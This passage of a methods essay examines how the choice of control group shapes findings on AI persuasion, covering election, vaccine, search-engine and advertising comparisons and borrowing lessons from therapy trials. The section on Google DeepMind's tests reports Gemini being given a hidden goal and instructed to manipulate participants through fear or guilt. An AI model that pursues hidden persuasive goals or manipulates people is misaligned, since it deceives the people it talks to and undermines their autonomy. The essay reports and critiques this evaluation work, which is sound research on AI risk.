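chatbot: 0.25 × 12.1 = 3.0 points

The chatbot would come out ahead although it persuades each user slightly less. If the two shares were reversed, the leaflet would win easily.

Researchers can't solve the problem afterwards by comparing only people who spent similar amounts of time, because the conversation depends on the person. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) illustrates this with an uncivil chatbot that talks to two people, a therapist aged 40 and an internet troll aged 22, who would presumably have very different exchanges with it. In the Chinese trial, 11.7% of the most engaged users vaccinated or booked, against 5.5% of the others, but parents who were already close to a decision may have had more to ask.

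### Chatbots against search engines

People who want political information can also look for it themselves. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, began with a survey of 2,499 adults just after the British general election of July 2024. Over the previous four weeks, 54% had used television for political news, 36% social media, 29% internet search and 9% AI chatbots. A control group that received no message would therefore have been an odd baseline for most of these voters.

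In the experiment that followed, 1,147 people researched two of four topics, such as immigration or climate change, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model). They rated true and false statements about all four topics on a seven-point scale before and after the research. Each person's two unresearched topics served as a no-message control.

Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and the chatbot helped about as much as the search engine. Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (0.19 to 0.32). The gain was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with search (−0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes against 19.8 for search users. Dropout was similar, at 5.9% and 7.3%, perhaps because both tasks took effort.

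Luettgau and colleagues go a little too far when they treat the two methods as practically equivalent. They decided in advance that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible, and they treat the fact that their interval contains this whole range as evidence of equivalence. The usual test requires the interval to fit inside the negligible range. By their reasoning, a very small study with a very wide interval would establish equivalence most easily. Their data are consistent with equal gains, but also with a gain from the chatbot that is about a third smaller or half larger than the average gain.

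The search arm is especially useful for interpreting changes in political views. Researching a topic moved people towards progressive positions on it, by 0.23 on the model's scale (0.13 to 0.33). The shift was about the same with search as with chatbots, with a difference of 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16), so something about the topics, or about the information available on them, may have caused it. With only unresearched topics as a baseline, the shift would have looked like evidence that chatbots push voters to the left.

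The UK AI Security Institute says in its summary that the result "even remained true when chatbots were prompted to be more persuasive". The evidence for this is indirect. In a separate study with 1,711 people, the researchers compared GPT-4o under persuasive or flattering instructions with ordinary GPT-4o and found no difference in knowledge. They didn't compare the persuasive version with search. They also told it to support a side picked at random, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. The study is reassuring about misinformation but provides little evidence about whether a chatbot promoting a particular side would move people further than a search engine does.

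Two other experiments used similar baselines. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, gave Americans ChatGPT, Google or no help with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. People with ChatGPT learned more than those without help, but mostly no more than those with Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found a clearer benefit when they gave Californian voters either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide for the 2024 ballot measures or an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot improved answers to in-depth questions and reduced overconfidence. A chatbot can find the relevant passage in a long guide, but readers need much less help finding it in a 600-word leaflet.

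Internet search is also becoming less useful as a non-AI baseline. Luettgau and colleagues note that most search engines now show AI-written summaries and that newer chatbots search the web. Repeating the experiment today could therefore mean comparing two AI products.

### How Google DeepMind's result depends on its cards

In Google DeepMind's tests of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues compared an AI with a control group that read one-sided information cards. To make the cards plausible, the researchers presented them as search results on policy, analysts' opinions on investments and focus-group reviews of health supplements. The nine studies covered these three topics and included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two versions of Gemini 3 Pro had the hidden goal of winning people over to a particular option. One was told to use manipulative tactics, such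 as appeals to fear or guilt, while the other had no instruction to manipulate and was told not to deceive.

The main outcomes were whether people who were neutral or leaned towards the promoted option moved at least halfway to full support, and whether people who leaned against it switched sides. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Outcome and subject | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate | AI told to manipulate minus cards (pp) |
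|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | +32 |
| Belief strengthened, policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | +9 |
| Belief strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% | +1 |
| Switched sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | +30 |
| Switched sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | +18 |
| Switched sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% | +9 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective on finance and least effective on health. For strengthened beliefs, that ranking comes entirely from differences in how often the cards strengthened beliefs. The manipulative AI did so least often on finance (49%) and most often on health (59%), but the rate for the cards ranged from 17% to 58% across topics. On health, the AI without manipulative instructions did significantly worse than the cards. For people who switched sides, the ranking depends less on the cards, because the AI's own rate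 was also highest on finance.

The authors recognise that stronger cards could partly explain the differences between topics, and suggest that reviews from a focus group may have appealed to people more than analysts' opinions did. They also have evidence that the AI was weaker on health, where participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive. People may also find it easy to strengthen a preference between two supplements and hard to move more money into one fund, whatever they read. If so, the low rate with the finance cards reflects the difficulty of the task, and subtracting it is correct. A no-message arm for each topic would show how much the cards moved people.

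The cards are also one-sided, unlike most existing material. Someone who searches for a policy will usually find arguments on both sides, which would presumably move fewer people towards the promoted option. The same AI would therefore probably look more persuasive if it were compared with a realistic page of search results.

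## Can AI effects be compared with effects from other studies?

Researchers can compare an AI's effect with a benchmark from a different experiment. For example, they can measure how far a chatbot moves voters, look up how far advertisements moved other voters in an earlier election, and divide one effect by the other. This is much cheaper than adding an advertisement arm to the AI experiment. But random assignment makes groups comparable only within an experiment, so the ratio also reflects every other difference between the two studies.

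The best-known comparison of this kind is the claim that AI is more persuasive than political advertising, made in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025).

### Four campaigns without a neutral arm

Lin and colleagues studied three national elections and a Massachusetts ballot measure. Participants stated their preferences before and after exchanging messages with an AI that argued for one side.

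| Campaign | What the AI argued for | Approximate shift towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 (2,306 people) | Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, 2024 (501 people) | Legalising psychedelics, or not | 10 points or more on a 0–100 scale |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | Carney or Poilievre | 10 pp in vote choice, among people who first backed the other side |
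| Polish presidential election, 2025 | Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 10 pp in vote choice, among people who first backed the other side |

The American election experiment measured preference on a scale from Harris to Trump. When 84% of the participants answered again, an average of 41 days later, about a third of the shift remained.

Lin and colleagues included no placebo arm or human persuader in any of their four experiments, so they could compare an AI only with another AI, usually one arguing for the opposing side, or with participants' own earlier answers.

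### Opposed AIs add their effects together

Let c be the average support for Harris that a neutral conversation would have produced. Suppose the pro-Harris AI raises that average by H and the pro-Trump AI lowers it by T. The gap between the two arms is then

(c + H) − (c − T) = H + T

The neutral average cancels out, so the experiment can show that the AIs persuade without measuring that average. But an advertisement's effect against a placebo corresponds to H alone, so comparing the whole gap with that effect would compare the combined effect of two AIs with the effect of one advertisement.

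Measuring the change from before to after the conversation avoids this double counting. Lin and colleagues report both figures for what people said they would do if the election were held that day.

| Vote for | AI for this candidate minus AI for the opponent (pp, 95% interval) | Before-to-after change with the AI for this candidate (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Harris | 3.06 (1.75 to 4.37) | 2.13 (1.21 to 3.05) |
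| Trump | 2.22 (1.01 to 3.42) | 1.41 (0.57 to 2.26) |
| Carney | 8.43 (5.06 to 11.79) | 4.99 (3.24 to 6.75) |
| Poilievre | 9.81 (6.74 to 12.87) | 7.20 (4.48 to 9.91) |

The gap is one-third to two-thirds larger than the change. In the Harris row, the remaining 0.9 points (approximately) of the gap come from the pro-Trump AI, which lowered the Harris vote.

Without a neutral arm, however, that change also includes any ordinary drift in people's answers. If drift added 0.6 points to the Harris vote in both arms, the pro-Harris AI would have raised the Harris vote by about 1.5 points instead of 2.1, and the pro-Trump AI would have lowered it by 1.5 instead of 0.9.

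### What the referees questioned

*Nature* also published the referees' reports and the authors' replies, under the article's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The referees didn't ask for a neutral or human arm, but they raised other objections to the comparisons.

In an extra arm in Canada and Poland, the AI had to persuade without facts. In Canada, the AI arguing for Poilievre raised his vote by 7.2 percentage points with facts and by 2.5 without them. The authors concluded that facts are central to how AI persuades. A referee pointed out that the instructions also banned rationality and critical thinking, and called them "extremely lobotomizing". If the instructions made the AI worse in general, the drop can't be attributed to the lack of facts alone.

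The authors replied that the AI had switched to storytelling and building rapport, and they added sample messages, one of which compares the economy to a ship in turbulent waters and then to a garden. This satisfied the referee. The samples show that the AI still wrote coherent appeals, but the authors also reported that it made far fewer pre-emptive counterarguments, so the arm differed in more than its use of facts.

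In a signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu suspected that a scale forcing a choice between two candidates might inflate the effects. The authors replied that answers to the vote question, which also allowed a third candidate or not voting, had shifted by a similar amount. Nai and Vargiu also doubted that advertising research was relevant to a study of conversations. The authors defended the comparison because the advertising studies, like their experiment, were about presidential elections, while earlier work on persuasive conversations mostly concerned prejudice and policy issues.

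Another referee asked the authors to soften the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads", believing that correcting for multiple comparisons would shrink the effects to the size of those found in earlier studies of human persuasion. The authors rightly replied that such corrections change p-values, not effect sizes. But in response to a concern that people who agree to chat with an AI may be unusually persuadable, they added that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the American election.

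### Checking the advertising benchmark

The claim was stronger in public accounts. Bailey and Torres (2025) write in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* makes the same comparison, which implies that those advertisements moved people by about one point on average.

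*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), the two referees' commentary published with the article in *Nature*, cites Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) for the average advertising effect. Those researchers tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. The average effect on a candidate's favourability was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale.

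Before anyone divides one study's effect by another's, the two should match on at least five things.

| What must match | AI in the American election | Advertisements in 2016 | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Own earlier answer, or an opposing AI | Placebo advertisement for car insurance | No |
| Audience | Likely Trump voters, for the 3.9 points | Supporters of all parties | No |
| Outcome | Preference between two candidates | Favourability of one candidate | Partly |
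| Timing | Straight after the conversation | In the same survey as the advertisement | Yes |
| Forced exposure | Paid participants, about six minutes | Survey participants, one short video | Partly |

The audience makes the most visible difference to the comparison. The 3.9 points describe one of the groups that moved most, while the advertising figure is an average over everyone. Across all participants, the AI's effect was 2 to 3 points, which is about twice the 2016 benchmark instead of four times. However, Coppock and colleagues found similarly small effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, so advertisements might not have moved opposing voters more than average. "Four times" could therefore be about right for opposing voters, though not for the electorate as a whole.

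The missing control matters most for the same group. Many participants started at one end of the scale. A Trump supporter at the Trump end can only stay there or move towards Harris, so a careless second answer can look like persuasion by the pro-Harris AI.

Even when two studies match in timing and forced exposure, neither result is a forecast for a real campaign. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the 2020 election. The sample included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout or on how favourably people saw the candidates. Dividing a chatbot's effect in a survey by a number near zero would give a very large ratio, mostly because the survey participants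 were paid to pay attention while the Facebook and Instagram users were scrolling as usual.

The benchmark also depends on the topic. According to an article on Brewminate, the researchers put the average effect of professional video ads on policy issues at about 4.5 points, several times the figure for presidential candidates. The article quotes the psychologist Sacha Altay, who finds the AI effects closer to those of experts talking to people one on one. By that standard, the chatbots were about as persuasive as existing methods.

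### Advertisements inside the experiment

A direct test requires randomly assigning some participants to watch advertisements. Two experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included such a group.

In the first, 5,198 Americans watched an unrelated placebo video, watched a three-minute persuasive video, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the persuasive video, a teacher explained why he supports cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, and the chatbot argued for the same policy. Compared with the placebo, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points on the researchers' five-point index and the persuasive video raised it by 0.349, equivalent to 9.1 and 8.7 points on a 0–100 scale. After five weeks, the effects were 5.2 and 4.9 points on the 0–100 scale. The difference between the chatbot and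 the persuasive video was not significant at either time.

Within the experiment, the chatbot was 1.04 times as persuasive as the video. If the researchers had left out the video and used the 2016 benchmark of 1.2 points, they could have reported that their chatbot was more than seven times as persuasive as an advertisement. With the benchmark of 4.5 points for issue advertisements, it would have been twice as persuasive.

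The teacher's video was a demanding comparison because the researchers chose it for its large effect in earlier research. The second experiment, with 5,267 people, therefore used ordinary campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better against these. Almost the same share of people supported the promoted position in both arms, and on the full five-point scale the advertisements were more persuasive by a small but statistically significant 0.059 points (p = .018).

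### How the chatbot became cheaper than the advertisement

Chen and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost outside a survey, and arrived at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for the chatbot against $100 for the advertisement. "Persuaded" here means that someone comes to support the policy, not that they change their vote. The calculation is

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ (survey effect × share of the effect that survives outside the survey)

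Both methods had a lasting survey effect of about 5 percentage points, so the result depends on the other two quantities. An unskippable YouTube advertisement costs about $0.05 per showing, according to campaign professionals. A conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68, depending on whether the campaign recruits people through a survey platform or advertisements on Meta.

The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the advertisement's survey effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest figure, citing the small effects of real campaigns and experts' overconfidence. For the chatbot, they assumed the entire effect would remain.

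| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement 1%, chatbot 100% (as published) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Advertisement 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $341–526 |

A conversation costs between 48 and 74 times as much as a showing, so the chatbot is cheaper per persuaded voter only if its effect survives at least that many times better than the advertisement's. The published figures are based on the assumption that it survives 100 times better. Somebody who chooses to talk to a chatbot probably does pay more attention than somebody waiting for a YouTube video, but the experiments don't show that the difference is that large. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions, and they acknowledge that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people in the survey did.

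They also counted a conversation as complete once the user had made a single statement, although the median participant in the survey took four turns. Of the 102 conversations that a $1 reward produced on Meta, only 73 went beyond one statement. Counting only those conversations raises the method's cost from $53 to about $73 per persuaded voter.

The chatbot's reach was also limited. About 8,250 people saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, and fewer than 1% of them had a conversation of two or more statements. The survey platform has only around 110,000 active American users, so the chatbot could persuade only about 5,500 voters there. The researchers therefore concluded that conventional advertising was easier to scale, even under assumptions that strongly favoured the chatbot.

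### A benchmark borrowed from the same team

In their 2026 comparison of frontier models, Chen and colleagues got a different result with newer AI. In August 2025, they randomly assigned participants discussing immigration to a placebo video, a short video by a human advocate, or one of four chatbots. Compared with the placebo, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 pp on average and the human video by 13.5 pp. Since all the participants were in the same experiment, this is good evidence that those four models were more persuasive than that video.

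The newer models may not account for the whole difference in effects. The chatbot also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation compared with about 260 to 280 in the 2025 experiments, and the instructions had changed.

The study had no advertisement arm for the minimum wage because a technical fault showed people a blank page instead of the video. The researchers moved these people to the placebo group and used the advertisement's effect from their own earlier experiment. That experiment was an unusually close match, with the same survey platform, the same kind of advertisement and nearly the same setting. Even so, the effect fell from 9.7 pp to 5.9 pp after the researchers reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones.

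The chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp, which exceeds the advertisement's by 3.9 pp using the original figure and by 7.7 pp using the adjusted one. Adjusting only for differences in audience nearly doubled the gap, even though both samples came from the same recruitment platform. Differences between people who watched advertisements in 2016 surveys and people who chatted with an AI in 2024 could easily matter more. The adjustment also covers only the characteristics that both surveys measured.

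A second experiment, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 without an advertisement arm. The researchers left it out because the earlier models had already outperformed human persuasion. Average effects relative to the placebo ranged from 11.8 pp for Grok to 18.7 pp for Claude. These can't be compared with the 13.5 pp for the August video, because every chatbot in November argued against the participant's initial view, while the August video was shown to both supporters and opponents. The randomized evidence for the paper's conclusion that modern models outperform campaign advertisements therefore comes only from the August experiment, with four models, one issue and one video.

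### Pooling unlike human baselines

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Every study compared AI directly with human persuasion, so the pooled estimate doesn't rely on human results taken from other studies.

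The average difference between AI and people was g = 0.02 in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. (Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.) This is half a point on a 0–100 scale if answers have a standard deviation of 25. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent difference.

The studies' results varied far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates how much of this variation reflects real differences between studies instead of sampling error, was 76%. The narrow interval around 0.02 therefore describes only the average difference across studies. If we assume for simplicity that the 12 estimates were equally precise, the true difference in a new study of the same general kind could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3, or from 6 points in favour of people to 7 in favour of AI.

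That average is hard to interpret because "human" meant something different in almost every study. The AI's opponents included paid quiz partners, campaign videos, other participants in a debate, foreign propagandists and amateur writers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI always raises support for the driving charge by 6 points:

| Human baseline (invented data) | Human effect (pp) | AI lead (pp) |
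|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 3 | +3 |
| Professionals | 6 | 0 |
| The best professionals | 9 | −3 |

The average lead is zero, although the AI clearly beats amateurs and loses to the best professionals. If another team repeats the amateur study, the average rises to 0.75 points even though neither the AI nor the people have changed. The pooled number depends on which opponents researchers happened to choose.

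Hölbling and colleagues tested the AI model, the format and the subject as explanations for their results, but they didn't record what kind of human persuasion the AI was compared with, so some of their findings may reflect differences in that comparison. When they considered all three factors together, Claude models appeared less persuasive than GPT-4 models, by 0.24 standard deviations. But two of the three Claude estimates came from the 2025 experiments with campaign videos, which may be harder to beat than the ordinary participants GPT-4 debated in its conversational estimates. In the 2026 comparison, which tested different models against the same placebo, Claude was the most persuasive.

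The same analysis ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. Such patterns can easily arise by chance when six coefficients are estimated from 12 results, as Hölbling and colleagues warn.

Two of the 12 estimates were based on readers' opinions of how effective a message was, rather than on changes in their own views. In the studies with campaign videos, the AI held a conversation while the human side couldn't reply, so the effect of the author can't be separated from the effect of the format.

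The search for studies ended on 22 May 2025, so the near-zero average covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Later experiments have mostly favoured AI in conversation. AI outperformed the immigration video, and in the 2026 experiments with graded human opponents it beat even elite debaters by 4.6 points, or about 0.18 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25. That is twice the upper end of the pooled interval. However, GPT-4o had no advantage over a leaflet on the HPV vaccine. Adding these results to the meta-analysis would probably raise its average, but the size of the increase would depend on how many research teams had compared AI with debaters rather than leaflets.

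## How should a researcher choose the comparison?

Clinical researchers have long debated control groups, because a depressed patient may improve with therapy, with any sympathetic listener or with no help at all. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials* that a trial's result depends as much on the control as on the treatment. A control that does patients little good raises the estimated benefit just as a better therapy would.

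### How much the control matters in therapy trials

*Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (2014) combined 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, with 2,730 patients and three kinds of control. A nocebo is something inactive that makes people do worse. The Mental Elf, a website about mental health research, gives the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of patients who respond divided by the number who don't. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if half of the therapy patients responded.

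| Control | Odds ratio for therapy (95% interval) | Share of controls who would respond |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological placebo | 1.65 (0.76 to 3.13) | 38% |
| No treatment | 2.36 (1.31 to 4.26) | 30% |
| Waiting list | 6.26 (3.90 to 10.1) | 14% |

People given no treatment had 2.9 times the odds of responding compared with people on a waiting list, although neither group received anything during the trial. This difference did not hold after an adjustment for publication bias, so it may be exaggerated.

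A larger and newer analysis of 333 trials also suggests that waiting lists inflate results (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024, *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*). Therapy had an effect of 0.95 standard deviations against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care, a gap of 0.32. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and those in usual care by 0.64. That difference of 0.27 could account for most of the gap, so the therapy probably wasn't much better in the waiting-list trials. One suggested reason why patients on waiting lists improve less is that they put off changing until their treatment starts. A persuasion study that promises its control group a chat later could have the same problem, if participants put off making up their minds.

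How well researchers run the control arm matters too. In *Control condition design and implementation features in controlled trials*, Mohr, Ho and colleagues (2014) found that treatments across 125 depression trials showed smaller benefits when therapists in the control arm had a manual, training and supervision. The equivalent in persuasion research is how well researchers pay and prepare the human persuaders.

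### The purpose comes first

In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health convened an expert panel to settle disputes about control groups in trials of behavioural treatments. The panel's report, *The Selection of Comparators for Randomized Controlled Trials of Health-Related Behavioral Interventions* (Freedland, King and colleagues, 2019), recommends choosing the comparison arm that best serves the trial's main purpose, even if that arm has other weaknesses.

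Researchers should first state their main question and pick the arm that would answer it most clearly. They should consider limitations and obstacles, such as ethics or money, only after that. If an obstacle rules out the arm and no small change would make it workable, they should consider a different question, because a convenient arm that doesn't fit would leave the original one unanswered.

The panel matches the control arm to the research question. To learn whether a treatment works at all, researchers can compare it with no treatment or a waiting list. To learn how well it works relative to a real alternative, they need to compare it with usual care or an established treatment. To learn why it works, they need to compare it with a version that lacks one ingredient. For example, at least 15 trials have compared a trauma therapy that uses eye movements with the same therapy without them.

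The panel calls a control arm "formidable" if it changes the outcome a lot by itself, "relevant" if it corresponds to something people really receive, and high in "resemblance" if it looks like the treatment. Researchers want all three properties, but no arm is ideal for all of them because they conflict. A chat about travel closely resembles a persuasive chat but has little relevance, while a public leaflet is relevant but has little resemblance to the chat. The panel also criticises the habit of treating the most formidable comparison as the most rigorous.

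These recommendations are a consensus among health research experts, not an experimental finding. But they apply well to AI persuasion, where researchers who seem to disagree about a control group are often trying to answer different questions.

### Four purposes and the arms that fit them

| Purpose | Fitting comparison arm | Claim the comparison can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Show that an AI can move opinion | Placebo conversation | The AI is more persuasive than other sources |
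| Rank the AI against people | People arguing for the same side in the same format, plus a placebo | The AI would beat other kinds of people |
| Find out why the AI works | The same AI without one feature | Using the AI would change views outside the study |
| Estimate what its use would add | Whatever the audience would otherwise get | The AI's arguments, and not its format or length, made the difference |

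For the first purpose, the panel would accept a control group that receives nothing, but a placebo conversation, ideally on several topics, is usually better in an online study and costs little more.

A study that ranks an AI against people also needs a placebo group, because two treatments can look alike when neither worked. The FDA's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) makes this point about drug trials, and uses the term "assay sensitivity" for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Suppose support for the driving charge averages 51 after a chatbot and 51 after a canvasser. Without a placebo group, nobody can tell whether both persuaded people or neither did. A clear win for either one would avoid this problem, since it would show that the study could detect a difference.

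Therapy researchers have difficulty finding out why a treatment works because therapists can rarely leave out one ingredient and keep everything else the same. Freedland and colleagues describe a depression trial that gave both groups 16 sessions over eight months. The control sessions were 30 minutes shorter, and only 73% of the control patients completed at least 12, compared with 87% of the therapy patients. Chatbot researchers can isolate a feature more easily when software controls it, as with access to a participant's data. Removing a feature through instructions is less reliable, as with the ban on facts in the Canadian and Polish election experiments.

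The fourth purpose requires knowing what the audience would otherwise see. When the worry is misuse, researchers call the answer marginal risk.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk a technology creates beyond what existing tools already allow. The researchers developed the idea for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and compared them with closed models and older technology such as web search. An open model can supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. The marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images, because open models let people without special skills make such images of specific individuals.

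Their framework has six steps, which extend naturally to persuasion:

1. Say who would try to persuade whom, and with what resources.
2. Describe the propaganda they can already produce.
3. Describe existing defences, such as the removal of fake accounts.
4. Measure what the AI adds.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse, one of them about disinformation, they found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies couldn't establish an increase in risk by themselves, though they weren't necessarily wrong. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

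A persuasion experiment supplies only part of the fourth step, because it measures the effect per person and not how many people a campaign can reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a propagandist can pay for human texts that reach 100,000 people and persuade 2% of them. AI texts persuade the same 2%, but for the same money they reach 300,000:

marginal effect = 300,000 × 0.02 − 100,000 × 0.02 = 4,000 more people persuaded

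An experiment could find no difference between AI and human texts even if using the AI would triple the campaign's effect. A chatbot could also prove very persuasive in an experiment but have little effect in a campaign because hardly anyone will talk to it.

The size of the marginal risk also depends on the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Every release can look safe against the newer baseline even as the total risk becomes unacceptable. If the first of five successive models moves opinion by 1 point more than human propaganda did, and each later model moves it by 1 point more than the one before, the fifth moves opinion by only 1 point more than the fourth but by 5 points more than the propaganda.

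The choice of comparison can affect safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes companies whose rules let them lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. In persuasion studies, a leaflet or human text from before chatbots provides a fixed baseline. Comparing a new chatbot with last year's is useful for tracking progress but can't show how much persuasive power AI as a whole has added.

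### A design with five arms

Suppose a city has a leaflet in favour of the driving charge and is considering a chatbot. Researchers randomly assign participants to one of five arms:

- a placebo conversation about travel
- the existing leaflet, which has 300 words
- a new text by a human writer, with 800 words
- a static text by the AI, also with 800 words
- a conversation in which the AI writes about 800 words

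The last four all argue for the charge. With invented averages in brackets, the most useful contrasts are these:

| Contrast | Difference (pp) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI conversation (60) − placebo conversation (51) | 9 | Can the AI move opinion on the charge? |
| AI conversation (60) − leaflet (55) | 5 | Does the chatbot persuade its users more than the leaflet persuades its readers? |
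| AI conversation (60) − static AI text (58) | 2 | Does the exchange add anything to the same amount of text? |
| Static AI text (58) − human text (57) | 1 | Does the AI write more persuasively than these writers? |
| Human text (57) − leaflet (55) | 2 | Would a new, longer text improve on the leaflet? |
| Leaflet (55) − placebo conversation (51) | 4 | Does the leaflet work at all? |

The chatbot's lead over the leaflet splits into three parts:

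60 − 55 = (60 − 58) + (58 − 57) + (57 − 55) = 2 + 1 + 2

The city could gain 2 of the 5 points by hiring a writer, and a third point by having an AI write the text. Only the last 2 points require a chatbot. A study that compared only the existing leaflet with the chatbot would have found the same 5 points, and the city might have bought a chatbot when a better leaflet would have provided most of the gain.

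Five arms allow ten contrasts, but some, such as AI conversation minus human text, change both author and format.

### What the extra arms cost

Detecting small differences takes many more participants. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each arm is about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the true difference. With a standard deviation of 25, a difference of 9 points needs about 120 people per arm, 2 points needs 2,450 and 1 point needs 9,800.

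Asking everyone for a rating before the study reduces the required sample sizes, because researchers can then adjust for initial ratings. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. A two-arm study of the 9-point effect then needs around 90 people in total. The five-arm study needs about 4,400 to detect the 2-point differences, and would probably still be too small to detect the AI's 1-point lead over the human writers.

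Testing more contrasts also raises the chance of a false positive. If all six true differences were zero, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 26%. A Bonferroni correction for six tests raises the required sample by about half. Researchers can avoid most of both problems by naming one or two main contrasts in advance and treating the rest as secondary.

Increasing the sample size does not solve the matching problem. If the static AI text is as long as the conversation, it is much longer than the leaflet. Limiting every arm to 300 words would remove this difference, but the city would never use a chatbot with that limit. The leaflet would also need its own placebo text, which would add a sixth arm.

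Freedland and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a new therapy takes ten sessions and an established one takes six. Cutting the new therapy to six sessions would equalise contact with therapists but wouldn't show which therapy is better in the form patients actually receive.

The panel is wary of adding even a third arm. "Answering one question well is better than answering multiple questions poorly," it argues, and extra arms cost money, expose more people to experimentation and can produce confusing patterns of results. But the FDA says it is often useful to have both a placebo and an active treatment as controls. Cost matters less in online persuasion studies, which don't have to pay a therapist for each additional patient. Results can still be confusing, as in the HPV vaccine trial, where the chatbots did better than no message but not better than the leaflet.

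### A simple control or a realistic one?

The best argument for a simple control is that many teams can use the same one. If they all used placebo conversations of the same length on the same topics, the control would no longer make their results differ. Leaflets and advertisements, by contrast, vary between countries and years. *Estimating the true effectiveness of smoking cessation interventions under variable comparator conditions* describes this problem in trials of behavioural treatments, where comparison arms vary substantially, appear to affect the results and are often poorly reported.

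A simple control also produces larger differences, so a small study is less likely to miss an effect. Mohr and colleagues recommend simple controls in early trials, where a false negative could end work on a useful treatment, and stricter controls later, when a false positive could put a useless treatment into practice. The same order makes sense for a health chatbot, but in a safety test a false negative is dangerous at any stage, because a very persuasive model could seem harmless if the control is a very persuasive advertisement.

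A realistic control is useful because it reflects a decision somebody has to make. A city, for example, would not be choosing between a persuasive chatbot and ten minutes of conversation about travel. Freedland and colleagues write that asking whether a treatment beats an alternative is worthwhile only if the alternative is a genuine one. They also consider it more important to answer a study's own question than to make its results easy to combine with other studies. Unrealistic controls can mislead, as in the depression trials, where years of comparisons with waiting lists made therapy look better than it did against usual care.

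A study meant to inform a decision should mainly compare the AI with a realistic alternative, such as existing persuasion. Adding a placebo conversation takes fairly few extra participants, because effects against it are usually large enough to detect with a small group. The placebo also shows whether a tie between the AI and the realistic alternative means that both worked or that neither did, and it gives other researchers a common reference point. For a first test of a new model, the placebo alone may be enough, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence that the model outperforms existing persuasion.

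### What a paper should report

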